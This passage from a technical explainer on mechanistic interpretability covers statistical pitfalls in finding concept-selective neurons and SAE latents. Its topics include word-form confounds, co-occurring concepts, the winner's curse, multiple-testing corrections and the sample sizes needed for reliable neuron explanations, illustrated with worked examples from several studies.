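Their most striking example is a latent that is sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". It looks more like a diffuse latent than a detector for any particular word, because it fires on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form, but these words don't share a form.

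An earlier study, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs. It used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings. In pairs with different meanings, SAE latents differed much more between the two sentences than GPT-2's own activations did. In some pairs, the strongest latent for each sentence matched the word's meaning there, such as "space" meaning outer space in one sentence and the gap between teeth in the other.

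Both results can be true, because an SAE may have a separate strongest latent for each meaning while many of its weaker latents respond to both. The larger distance between SAE latents is also weak evidence by itself, because sparse activations can differ a lot between any two sentences. Minegishi and colleagues found that an SAE with random activations got the best possible score for telling different meanings apart, so they recommend scoring same-meaning pairs as well.

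### Does removing the word-form effect help?

Ait Hou and Hwa ran several tests of whether sense-blind neurons matter in practice. They replaced the activations of selected GPT-2 neurons with their averages and measured how well the model predicted words that fit the intended meaning. Its accuracy, normally 73 per cent, fell by 8 percentage points when they replaced neurons that distinguish the meanings, and by less than 1 point when they replaced sense-blind neurons.

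They then trained classifiers to identify a word's meaning from its activations. The classifiers were right 89.8 per cent of the time with the most sense-selective quarter of neurons, 88.3 per cent with all neurons and 83.6 per cent with sense-blind neurons. The high accuracy with sense-blind neurons suggests that neurons which look uninformative individually can carry information about meaning together.

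A further test used ROME, a method for changing a fact stored in a language model. Limiting the edit to sense-selective neurons slightly improved how well it preserved the word's other meaning. The score for this rose from 0.519 to 0.540, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002).

Finally, Ait Hou and Hwa tried to correct the polysemanticity scores of neurons that respond reliably to particular words by subtracting an estimate of the word-form effect. On average across GPT-2's layers, this reclassified 10.4 per cent of the neurons that the original score had flagged as polysemantic. They regard this as a lower bound because they corrected only the top 50 neurons for each word.

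They also removed 20 directions associated with word form from the activations, which cut the lexical contribution ratio by 37 per cent in GPT-2 and 51 per cent in another model. However, they report that this made same-word pairs more similar and same-meaning pairs less similar. Those changes would have widened the gap between the two, so some of the figures must have the wrong sign.

These experiments are good evidence that word form contributes to measured overlap, but they don't establish how much polysemanticity it explains. About 57 per cent of the input pairs that activated flagged neurons shared a word form, but the dataset consisted of words chosen for having two meanings, and Ait Hou and Hwa say the figure isn't a general rate. They also accept that superposition exists. Their main comparison measures the similarity of whole layers, so it can't show how many concepts a single neuron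 represents.

### What it costs to separate two concepts

The simplest remedy is to merge labels that mean the same thing before scoring. Merging "superhero" and "super-hero" lowers a perfect superhero detector's entropy from 0.69 nats to 0 without discarding any exemplars. If the concepts are really different, other data is needed to tell which of them the neuron responds to.

**Single-concept inputs.** A researcher can keep only inputs that contain exactly one labelled concept. This stops labelled concepts from affecting each other's scores by appearing together, but it discards a lot of data when the concept set is large. With 50 concepts, if each of the other 49 appeared independently in 5 per cent of sofa photographs, only 8 per cent of sofa photographs would contain none of them. The researcher would need about 360 sofa photographs to find 29 without any of the other concepts. The researcher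 would also miss any neuron that responds only to two concepts together.

**Conditioning on the other concept.** It takes less work to deal with one suspicious pair at a time, by measuring the response to sofas separately for photographs with and without dogs. The table of ski and sofa examples above shows how much this reduces the sample. The remaining photographs may also differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues observed that photographs of skateboards without people show more varied viewpoints, so a neuron might fail to respond to those skateboards because of the angle, even if it doesn't depend on the person.

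Matched pairs avoid this problem because the two inputs differ only in the concept of interest, such as photographs of the same sofa with and without a dog. If the dog had no effect, the neuron would respond more strongly to the version with the dog in all of five pairs only 1 time in 32, or about 3 per cent of the time. Five pairs can therefore show that the dog matters. Showing that the sofa doesn't matter is harder, and still takes about 29 sofas without dogs to rule out a response rate above 10 per cent. Natural matched pairs are also rare, and editing an object out of a photograph can leave traces that affect the neuron.

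A factorial design includes every combination of the concepts, as in the study of word forms. Two concepts have four combinations, so 29 examples of each require 116 inputs. Fifty concepts form 1,225 pairs, and if each input served only one pair, getting 29 inputs that contain both members of every pair would take about 35,500 inputs. It makes more sense to use the design only for pairs that a less demanding score has already flagged. The rarest combination limits the sample size. Ait Hou and Hwa, for example, could find usable synonyms for only 251 of their 407 words.

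### Neurons that respond to a combination

So far we have assumed that the neuron detects only one of the two concepts. But networks learn from data in which concepts appear together, so a neuron may come to represent the combination. If so, removing the inputs that contain both concepts would hide what the neuron does.

Image classifiers seem to depend on familiar combinations. The replication of Singh and colleagues' work tested a standard classifier on the 20 COCO-Stuff categories that depended most on a companion. Its mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks images containing a category above those without it, was 65.0 out of 100 with the usual companion present and 23.9 without it. Average precision tends to be lower for rarer targets, so this gap may overstate the effect.

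SAEs can create mixtures of their own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial activations containing two features. When the features were independent, the latent learned only the more common one. When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the latent also picked up the second, at about a quarter of the strength, because mixing them reduces the SAE's average reconstruction error. When the features were correlated but could also appear separately, a strong enough penalty on activity prevented the mixing, as did giving the SAE a latent for each feature.

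To look for this in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had absorbed part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. The old latents changed along the new latents' directions more than chance would predict. The effect was much smaller in wide SAEs but still present in the largest, which had 65,536 latents. Concepts that appear together are therefore the most likely to produce a false second meaning and also the most likely to be mixed by an SAE.

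A factorial design can distinguish these cases. The table shows three neurons that each fire on 90 per cent of photographs with both a dog and a sofa. The last column gives their entropy on the earlier four-concept set, assuming that 40 per cent of dog photographs show a sofa and 40 per cent of sofa photographs show a dog.

| Neuron | Dog and sofa | Dog, no sofa | Sofa, no dog | Neither | Entropy (nats) |
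|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog detector | 90% | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Responds to either | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2% | 0.80 |
| Responds only to the combination | 90% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.89 |

Only the neuron that responds to either concept is polysemantic, yet its entropy is between those of the other two. The combination neuron has the highest entropy because it responds equally to "dog" and "sofa" but fires on only 37 per cent of the photographs of each, so false alarms on cars and trees make up a larger share of its response. A few photographs of dogs without sofas are usually enough to distinguish the combination neuron from the dog detector. With three such photographs, the dog detector would miss all three only once in a thousand times, while the combination neuron would fire on at least one about 6 per cent of the time.

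La Rosa and Gilpin's method can describe some combinations directly because it searches for logical formulas such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". Its AND requires both concepts to occupy the same pixels, so a formula can express "white cat" but not "dog next to a sofa".

Partial mixtures like those in Chanin and colleagues' experiment are harder to detect. The latent would fire whenever the first feature was present, with or without the second, so its firing rates could look like those of a pure detector. But its activation would be roughly a quarter stronger when both features were present. If the standard deviation of the activations is half their average, a one-sided 5 per cent test needs about 50 inputs with both features and 50 with only the first to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

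## Can the most selective neurons found in a small dataset be trusted?

The most selective neurons found in a small dataset are usually less selective than their scores suggest, and some may not be selective at all. A neuron reaches the top of a ranking partly because of how it behaves and partly because errors in measurement raised its score. The errors will be different in a second dataset, so the neuron's score tends to fall.

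With 50 concepts and five exemplars of each, the earlier neuron that fires at random on 2 per cent of inputs scored 0 about 3 per cent of the time. In a network with 10,000 of these diffuse neurons and 100 perfect detectors, about 340 diffuse neurons would score 0, along with all 100 detectors. If a researcher scored those 440 neurons again on a new dataset of the same size, all 100 detectors would score 0 again, but only about 12 of the diffuse neurons would.

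### How far the best score overstates

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size in a different setting, where a language model proposes several changes to itself and keeps the one that tests best. The same formula applies to neurons if their true scores and the errors both follow normal distributions. The best score then overstates the neuron's true value by an average of

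(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between neurons. The last term, κ, is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are neurons. It is 2.5 for 100 neurons, 3.2 for 1,000 and about 4.1 for 25,000.

For example, suppose the true entropies in a layer and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 0.071, and h² is one half. Among 25,000 neurons, the lowest score will be about 0.29 nats below average, but that neuron's true entropy will be only about 0.14 below average. Its score on a new dataset would therefore be only about half as far below average.

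The overstatement of 0.14 nats depends more on the amount of noise than on the number of neurons. It would still be 0.09 nats with only 100 neurons, but would fall to about 0.02 nats with ten times as much data, assuming the error variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data.

Choosing neurons with a cut-off has the same effect, even if the researcher tests only one neuron. A neuron whose true score misses the cut-off by one standard deviation of the noise will pass about 16 per cent of the time. When it passes, its measured score is better than its true score by about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

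### Thousands of chances to be wrong

Testing each neuron for statistical significance doesn't solve this problem by itself. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the neuron and the concept are unrelated. If a researcher accepts p-values below 0.05, about one in 20 unrelated pairs will pass. A search of 25,000 neurons and 16 concepts covers 400,000 pairs, so about 20,000 could pass by chance.

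*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested.

The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with randomized weights. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the untrained network and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. The paper deliberately left the p-values uncorrected and says that these weak correlations would probably not survive correction.

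### Coloured shapes and an entropy that can't reach zero

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues searched for selective neurons in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They generated 500 images of simple shapes, each with one to five objects. Each object has one of five shapes, one of six colours and one of five positions, which gives 16 features. They recorded 24,576 neurons in CLIP's image encoder, counted the features in each neuron's top 30 images and computed the entropy of the counts. They called the neurons with the lowest entropy "feature neurons".

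Every object has a shape, a colour and a position, so each one adds three features to the counts. A single feature can therefore make up at most one third of the counts, and the entropy can't be lower than ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Only a neuron whose top images all showed the same kind of object in the same place, such as a red circle in the centre, could reach this minimum.

A neuron that responds only to red scores much higher. If its top images each contain one object, red has a share of 1/3, and the five shapes and five positions have about 1/15 each. The entropy is

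(1/3) ln 3 + 10 × (1/15) ln 15 = 2.17 nats.

A diffuse neuron has a true entropy of 2.77 nats, almost exactly the maximum of ln 16. The usable range for a colour neuron is therefore 0.6 nats rather than the full 2.77.

Images with several objects reduce this range further, because the other objects add their colours to the counts even if the neuron responds only to the red one. The table compares a perfect red neuron with a diffuse one, assuming that each top image contains one red object and that the generator drew all other features independently and with equal probability. The last column shows how far below 2.77 the lowest-scoring of 24,576 diffuse neurons would fall by chance, assuming that each neuron's top 30 images are an independent random draw.

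| Objects per image | True entropy of a perfect red neuron | Gap to a diffuse neuron | Largest chance dip among 24,576 diffuse neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 2.74 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

If the number of objects varies evenly from one to five, the average image has three, and at that number the chance dip is slightly larger than the gap. The perfect neuron's score would also be biased somewhat downward, averaging about 2.68, compared with 2.69 for the diffuse neuron with the largest chance dip. If the top images only have to contain red, the gap shrinks to about 0.05.

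Neurons in a network aren't independent, because many respond to similar things. This leaves fewer separate chances for a lucky score, but the effect is modest. With the equivalent of 1,000 independent neurons, the largest dip for three-object images would still be about 0.06.

Scoring each attribute separately would help. A perfect red neuron's colour entropy would be 0 on single-object images, because shapes and positions would no longer count. On three-object images, the gap for colour alone would be 0.21 nats, while the largest dip due to chance would be about 0.15 nats.

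### What the top images can show

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report that the top images of their feature neurons mostly contain a single, distinct object with the preferred feature. This finding is a good reply to the calculation for three-object images, because a colour neuron is much easier to recognise when its images contain only one object.

However, the dataset probably has too few single-object images to fill the lists. If each number of objects is equally common, there are about 100 such images, including about 17 of each colour and 20 of each shape. A list of 30 is therefore distorted in the same way as any list longer than the supply of exemplars. A perfect circle neuron that fills its remaining places with two-object images containing a circle would score about 2.49. A neuron that responds equally to circles and squares has 40 single-object images, so it can fill its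 list and score about 2.46.

Selecting the lowest scores would therefore slightly favour the two-shape neuron. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found that many of their feature neurons prefer several features, and they treat this as evidence of superposition. One, for example, prefers circles, squares and the colour pink. The selection method may have made such neurons look more typical of the network than they are.

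Low entropy can also indicate that a neuron responds more to images with fewer objects. A neuron that responds to any single object on a plain background has only 30 objects in its list, compared with 90 in a list of three-object images. The smaller sample increases the downward bias in entropy, so the neuron would score about 2.69 on average. That is as low as the lowest-scoring diffuse neuron in the three-object calculation, even though this neuron does not select for shape, colour or position.

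Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also mapped the activation of the neuron that prefers circles, squares and pink within several images, including some with one object. The activation was high when a preferred feature was present and low throughout an image that contained only a triangle. This is better evidence than the entropy score, since no other object in a single-object image could have caused the response. But the images came from the same 500 that the researchers had used to find the neuron, and so few images can't establish how it responds to all 16 features.

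They also caution that high entropy doesn't make a neuron meaningless, because the neuron may respond to features that are rare or absent in the dataset.

Synthetic images make it easy to run a stronger test. There are 150 combinations of shape, colour and position, so one image of each would give every colour 25 exemplars. With a top-25 list, a perfect red neuron would score 2.17, while the most selective-looking of 24,576 diffuse neurons would score about 2.5 by chance. These 150 images would distinguish colour neurons from diffuse ones far better than the original 500. A researcher could then check the best-scoring neurons on newly generated images with different sizes and backgrounds.

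### A superposition measure that can't detect sharing

The study goes on to ask whether features that share neurons are harder for CLIP to tell apart. It takes the 1,000 neurons with the lowest entropy and defines the superposition of two features, f₁ and f₂, as

S(f₁, f₂) = Σ (a₁ + a₂) / (sum of the neuron's 16 shares),

where a₁ and a₂ are a neuron's shares for the two features and the outer sum runs over the 1,000 neurons. A neuron's 16 shares always add up to one, so the denominator has no effect. S is simply the total share of the first feature plus the total share of the second.

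This sum is the same whether or not the two features share neurons. In the first case below, one neuron responds to both red and square. In the second, each feature has its own neuron.

| | Neuron 1: red | Neuron 1: square | Neuron 2: red | Neuron 2: square | S | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared neuron | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Two separate neurons | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

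Multiplying the two shares within each neuron before adding them up would distinguish the two cases, as the last column shows.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues plot S for pairs of features against two measures of how well CLIP's final output separates them: the distance between the average outputs for the two features, and how often an image's output is closer to the wrong average. Pairs with a higher S tended to be closer together and have more errors. They call this a weak correlation that needs further investigation, although they describe superposition as a "key bottleneck" in their conclusion.

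The correlation could arise without any shared neurons. There are six colours but only five shapes and five positions, so a diffuse neuron gives each colour a share of 1/18 and each shape or position a share of 1/15. Over 1,000 diffuse neurons, S would be 111 for a pair of colours and 133 for a pair of positions. If CLIP's output separates colours better than positions, pairs with a higher S will be closer together even though no neuron is selective. The plot also contains less evidence than its 120 points suggest, because 16 feature totals determine every value of S.

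### Diagnosis codes in a model for tables

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) describes a more formal search for "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to only one concept, such as a person's grandmother. The search examined TabPFN, a network trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. It used tables of emergency department visits at a Boston hospital, and the concepts were the patients' diagnosis codes. At the broadest level there are 24 codes, each a single letter.

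The search covered 2,304 neurons, 192 in each of 12 layers. For each neuron and code, Knauer and Rodner estimated the mutual information between the neuron's activation and whether the patient had the code. They then calculated the fraction of neurons with at least as much mutual information about that code, which we can call the neuron's tail fraction. They define two scores:

surprisal = −ln(tail fraction)

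selectivity = surprisal for this code / sum of the neuron's surprisals for all codes.

The neuron with the most information about a code has a tail fraction of 1/2,304 and a surprisal of 7.74, while a neuron in the middle of the ranking has a surprisal of 0.69. Selectivity is close to 1 if a neuron ranks high for one code and near the bottom for all the others.

Surprisal depends only on rank, so every code has a neuron with a surprisal of 7.74, barring ties. This would be true even if someone assigned the codes to patients at random. A high surprisal therefore can't show that a neuron has learned anything about a diagnosis.

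Selectivity does have a useful null distribution. Knauer and Rodner assume that, if neurons and codes are unrelated, a neuron's ranks for different codes are independent. Its surprisals then behave like independent draws from an exponential distribution. Dividing each by their sum is equivalent to breaking a stick of length 1 at C − 1 random points, where C is the number of codes. The first piece is longer than s only if all C − 1 breaks fall beyond s, so

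P(selectivity ≥ s) = (1 − s)^(C − 1).

This is the upper tail of the Beta(1, C − 1) distribution. With 20 codes, the average selectivity would be 0.05, and a given pair would exceed 0.5 about twice in a million tries.

To correct for the size of the search, Knauer and Rodner take the smaller of the tail fraction and this probability and multiply it by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons and the 2 accounts for the two tests on each pair. The smallest possible tail fraction is 1/N, which becomes 2C after the correction, so surprisal can never make a pair significant. They acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the result.

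The table shows the pair they judged best for each of four prediction tasks, based on both surprisal and selectivity. Code Q covers congenital malformations, and code V covers transport accidents. The ranks are calculated from the published surprisals.

| Prediction task | Training sample | Code | Neuron's rank for the code | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 2,712 | Q | 5th | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
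| Admission to hospital | 10,000 | V | 7th | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | 512 | V | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | 2,948 | V | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four pairs are significant, and both would remain so after a further correction for searching four tasks. The published p-values fit a count of about 16 to 20 codes rather than 24, possibly because some codes did not occur in every sample. With 24 codes, the formula would give a p-value of about 0.00000001 for the first pair. The smaller count makes the p-values larger, so it doesn't exaggerate the findings.

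### Neurons that rank low for everything else

The p-values depend heavily on the assumption that a neuron's ranks for different codes are independent. A selectivity of 0.73 with a surprisal of 6.13 means that the neuron's surprisals for all the other codes add up to only 2.3. If there are 19 other codes, independent ranks would give an average total of 19. Nearly 90 per cent of the network's neurons have at least as much information about a typical other code as this neuron does.

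A neuron that really responds only to congenital malformations would look like this, but so would a neuron that had almost no information about any patient and happened to rank high for a single code. Low ranks are likely to occur together, because a neuron whose activation hardly varies will rank near the bottom for every common diagnosis. But for a very rare code, the mutual information estimates are mostly noise, so even an uninformative neuron can rank at the top.

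Suppose a tenth of the neurons rank in the bottom tenth for all 19 common codes, and a 20th code is so rare that chance determines its ranks. Each of the top five places for the rare code then has a one-in-ten chance of going to one of these uninformative neurons. There is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them reaches the top five, and its selectivity would be at least 0.75. The formula, which assumes independence, would give that neuron a corrected p-value of about one in a million.

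This is only a possible explanation. Knauer and Rodner don't report how many patients had code Q or code V, or how many neurons rank low for most codes. They warn that their tests ignore variations caused by scarce data, dependence between layers, and dependence between related codes. They also say they found no true grandmother cell, since no selectivity was above 0.73.

Another reason for caution is that three of the four searches selected code V (transport accidents), but each selected a different neuron for it. TabPFN has the same weights in all four tasks, so a neuron dedicated to transport accidents might be expected to appear more than once, although the model's activations also depend on the examples it receives.

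Knauer and Rodner also suggest that the neuron for hospital admission may represent a chest injury from a transport accident. Among patients with code V, its activations were most closely related to recent hospital stays, oxygen saturation and the urgency score that staff assign on arrival. But these were the top three of 64 patient features, so finding them involved a second search on an even smaller group. If only 20 patients had the code, the best of 64 unrelated features would typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with the neuron.

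A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), suggests that the original pairs may not be robust. It excluded codes with fewer than 100 cases and tested significance by shuffling the labels instead of using the formula. Fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were significantly related to specific codes. Neither V nor Q appeared among the best pairs for any task. Those pairs involved codes for mental disorders, heart failure and cancer, among others.

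The follow-up used mutual information itself rather than ranks, a newer version of TabPFN, and different samples, so it isn't a direct replication. All 24 broad codes seem to have passed the 100-case minimum, so V and Q probably aren't extremely rare in the hospital's data as a whole, but they could still be rare in the samples for individual tasks, the smallest of which had 352 visits.

### Correcting for every pair

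The simplest remedy for multiple testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The shapes study has 24,576 neurons and 16 features, so a threshold of 0.05 would become about 0.00000013. The number of tests has to include every neuron-feature pair the researcher searched, even if the paper describes only three neurons.

Such a strict threshold can be impossible to reach with few exemplars. With 10,000 neurons and 50 concepts, the threshold is 0.0000001. If each concept has three exemplars, there are 551,300 ways to choose three inputs out of 150. Even a neuron that ranks all three exemplars of a concept at the top would have a p-value of 1 in 551,300, or about 0.0000018, and would fail. With four exemplars per concept, a perfect ranking has a p-value of about 0.000000015 and passes.

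The Benjamini–Hochberg method is a less strict alternative that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those that pass. If 200 neurons pass at a rate of 5 per cent, about ten or fewer should be false on average. This is often good enough for a researcher who plans to check the neurons again, but it is less suitable for a claim about one particular neuron, which could be one of the false ones.

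Units that respond to similar inputs complicate these corrections. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes knockoffs for SAE latents. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with other latents but no connection to the concept. The researcher keeps only latents that do clearly better than their copies, using a cut-off that limits the false discovery rate. Making good copies requires a model of how the activations are distributed. The paper describes a version for normal distributions, which may fit poorly when latents are zero on most inputs.

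A neuron can also pass any of these tests without being selective. It may respond to dogs more than chance would explain, but respond to cars as well. With enough data, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* therefore also requires a minimum effect size in one of its analyses. A neuron must pass a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.001, and across random pairs of one AI-written and one human text, it must be more active on the same kind of text at least 70 per cent of the time.

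### Choosing and scoring on separate data

A correction limits the number of false discoveries, but the neurons that pass still have inflated scores. To remove this winner's curse, researchers can choose neurons on one set of inputs and score them on another. Errors in the second set did not affect the choice, so they are as likely to lower a score as to raise it. The second set also needs a much milder correction, because fewer neurons and concepts are tested. If ten neurons are each tested for one concept, the significance threshold is 0.05 divided by 10, or 0.005.

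A study of how language models solve planning puzzles shows how much this can matter. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated two kinds of difficulty for 1,040 puzzles, based on which models solved them. An earlier version of the study examined 5,120 neurons in one layer of the language model Qwen 3.5 27B. For each kind of difficulty, it chose the 50 neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with it across all the puzzles. It then trained a predictor of puzzle difficulty on these neurons, leaving out one of eight puzzle types at a time.

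The researchers tested the predictor on puzzles left out of its training, but they had already used those puzzles to choose its neurons. In the revised version, Huang and colleagues choose the 50 neurons again for each round, using only the training puzzles. The table gives the prediction errors for both versions, and lower is better.

| Difficulty | Version | 50 chosen neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
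| First kind | Neurons chosen on all puzzles | 0.79 | 1.98 |
| First kind | Neurons chosen on training puzzles only | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| Second kind | Neurons chosen on all puzzles | 2.53 | 3.65 |
| Second kind | Neurons chosen on training puzzles only | 4.75 | 4.18 |

In the earlier version, the chosen neurons did much better than the whole layer, which seemed to show that a few neurons held most of the information about difficulty. In the revised version, they did worse. The whole-layer errors also changed, so the new selection method wasn't the only difference between the versions. But choosing neurons on the test puzzles is a mistake that would produce an advantage like the original one.

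The earlier version used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which labelled 4,972 of the 5,120 neurons (97 per cent) as selective for one kind of difficulty or the other, so the correction hardly narrowed the search. One likely reason is that much of the variation in difficulty is between the eight puzzle types, so treating the 1,040 puzzles as independent observations greatly overstates the evidence. With only eight independent observations, the best of 5,120 unrelated neurons would have a correlation of about 0.96, and the 50th best about 0.83.

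Photographs of the same dog, paragraphs of the same article or visits by the same patient should therefore not be split between the two sets of inputs. Knauer and colleagues, for example, removed from their training data any patients who also appeared in the test data. Huang and colleagues held out whole puzzle types, which is a harder test because the neurons have to work on a type of puzzle that was not used to choose them.

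When a chosen neuron scores well on new data, its score should also be compared with those of random neurons on the same data, to show how much of its performance is special to it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compared several ways to choose a small number of neurons in language models and tested the choices on held-out text. The best methods had nearly identical results, but even randomly chosen neurons contained substantial information about the target.

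The main drawback of splitting a dataset is that each half has fewer exemplars. With ten photographs per concept, a researcher would have five for choosing neurons and five for scoring them. Swapping the halves and repeating the procedure uses every photograph for both purposes, but no photograph is used to score neurons it helped choose. The two halves may select different neurons, in which case the averaged score describes the selection method rather than any particular neuron. If the same neuron ranks first in both halves, that is much stronger evidence of selectivity than ranking first once, because a diffuse neuron would have to do so by chance twice.

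## How many exemplars per concept are enough?

About 30 exemplars of a concept are enough to measure a neuron's response rate for that concept to within 25 percentage points, and about 184 are enough for 10 points. Researchers need more to choose the best of many concepts for a neuron, and far fewer to test only whether the neuron responds more often than chance would explain.

### Neuron identification as learning in reverse

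These figures follow from a theory in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), which compares neuron identification with machine learning. Neuron identification means searching through many concepts for the one that best describes a fixed neuron, much as training a network means searching through many possible networks for one that matches a fixed set of human labels.

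A concept can match a neuron on the probing dataset partly by luck, just as a network can match its training examples partly by luck and then do worse on new ones. Learning theory already has bounds on how much worse the network can do, and Yan and colleagues adapt them to matches between concepts and neurons.

Let sim(f, c) be the true similarity between a neuron f and a concept c over all possible inputs, and let ŝim(f, c) be the similarity measured on the probing dataset. For a single concept, let r(δ) be a margin of error that the measurement exceeds with probability at most δ. If the concept set C has |C| members, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

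|ŝim(f, c) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every concept c in C.

Dividing δ by |C| works like the Bonferroni correction. Each concept has a probability of at most δ/|C| of breaking its margin, so the probability that any of them does is at most δ.

A second result covers the concept that a researcher actually chooses. If ĉ has the highest measured similarity and c* has the highest true similarity, then with the same probability

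sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c*) − 2r(δ/|C|).

The margin doubles because the chosen concept's score may be too high while the best concept's score is too low.

Both results assume a finite concept set and independently drawn inputs. They apply to similarity scores, not directly to entropy. But the entropy of firing rates is computed from one firing rate per concept, and that rate is recall, one of the scores Yan and colleagues analyse.

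### Which inputs count

The simplest similarity score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the label agree. Its margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent observations can stray from the true average:

r(δ) = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of inputs. Other scores use only part of the dataset, so n has to be an effective sample size. Recall, for example, is the share of a concept's exemplars on which the neuron fires. It is the same as accuracy calculated on the exemplars alone, so only they count.

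The table gives the effective sample size for a dataset of 10,000 random inputs and a neuron that fires on 5 per cent of them. The common concept appears in 5 per cent of inputs and the rare one in 0.1 per cent, matching two cases that Yan and colleagues simulated.

| Score | What it measures | Effective sample size | Common concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often neuron and label agree | All inputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
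| AUROC | How often a random exemplar activates the neuron more than a random input without the concept | All inputs × ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the concept's frequency | 475 | 10 |
| Precision | Share of the neuron's firings that are on the concept | Inputs on which the neuron fires | 500 | 500 |
| Recall | Share of exemplars on which the neuron fires | Exemplars of the concept | 500 | 10 |
| Intersection over union | Inputs with both a firing and the concept, divided by inputs with at least one | Inputs with at least one | 700 | 501 |

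Yan and colleagues list the last three sizes as fractions of the dataset in their main table but derive them as counts in an appendix, and only the counts give sensible margins. Accuracy uses every input, but it is a poor score for rare concepts because a neuron that never fires would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Sample sizes for recall

The next table gives the formula's margins for recall at 95 per cent confidence. The third column covers 1,000 candidate concepts at once, each with the stated number of exemplars. The last two columns give exact 95 per cent binomial intervals for a single concept.

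| Exemplars | Hoeffding margin, one concept | Hoeffding margin, 1,000 concepts | Exact interval if the neuron fires on half | Exact interval if it fires on about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.43 | ±0.73 | 0.19–0.81 | 0.55–1.00 |
| 30 | ±0.25 | ±0.42 | 0.31–0.69 | 0.73–0.98 |
| 100 | ±0.14 | ±0.23 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.82–0.95 |
| 184 | ±0.10 | ±0.17 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.85–0.94 |
| 530 | ±0.06 | ±0.10 | 0.46–0.54 | 0.87–0.92 |

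Considering 1,000 concepts instead of one raises the number of exemplars needed for a margin of 0.10 from 184 to about 530 per concept. The increase is modest because the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Halving the margin has a larger effect, requiring four times as many exemplars. The chosen concept's recall can fall short of the best by up to twice the margin, so guaranteeing that it is within 0.10 of the best requires a margin of 0.05, or about 2,120 exemplars for each of the 1,000 concepts.

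The exact intervals are narrower because they use the fact that a neuron either fires on an exemplar or doesn't, while Hoeffding's inequality allows for any value between 0 and 1. Even in the worst case, when the neuron fires on half of the exemplars, just over 100 are enough for an exact interval with a margin of 0.10. The Hoeffding figures are useful for planning, but a researcher who already has the data should report an exact interval.

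The Wilson interval is a better choice than the familiar confidence interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If a neuron fires on none of ten exemplars, the familiar interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.28. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a 2026 study of how SAE latents change between training runs, reports both intervals and describes the Wilson interval as typically more reliable for rates near 0 and 1.

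All of these figures are counts of exemplars. If a concept appears in one input in 1,000, a researcher who samples inputs at random must label about 184,000 inputs to find 184 exemplars.

### Simulations with a common and a rare concept

Yan and colleagues checked their theory on artificial data with known true similarities. The neuron fires on 60 per cent of exemplars of the common concept and 90 per cent of those of the rare one, but the rare concept accounts for only 1.8 per cent of its firings. They drew 1,000 random datasets and recorded the 95th percentile of the error.

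Accuracy had the smallest error for both concepts. For the common concept, AUROC came next, and the other three scores had similar errors. AUROC did better than its effective sample size suggests, because the bounds are worst-case guarantees and don't have to rank the scores in the same order as the actual errors.

For the rare concept, AUROC and recall had much larger errors than precision and intersection over union. Yan and colleagues suggest switching to another score when a concept is rare. However, they measured absolute errors, and the rare concept's true precision is only 0.018. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error in precision is about 0.006, or a third of the true value. The typical error in recall is about 0.1, or about a ninth of its true value of 0.9. Switching scores therefore might not make it easier to compare neurons.

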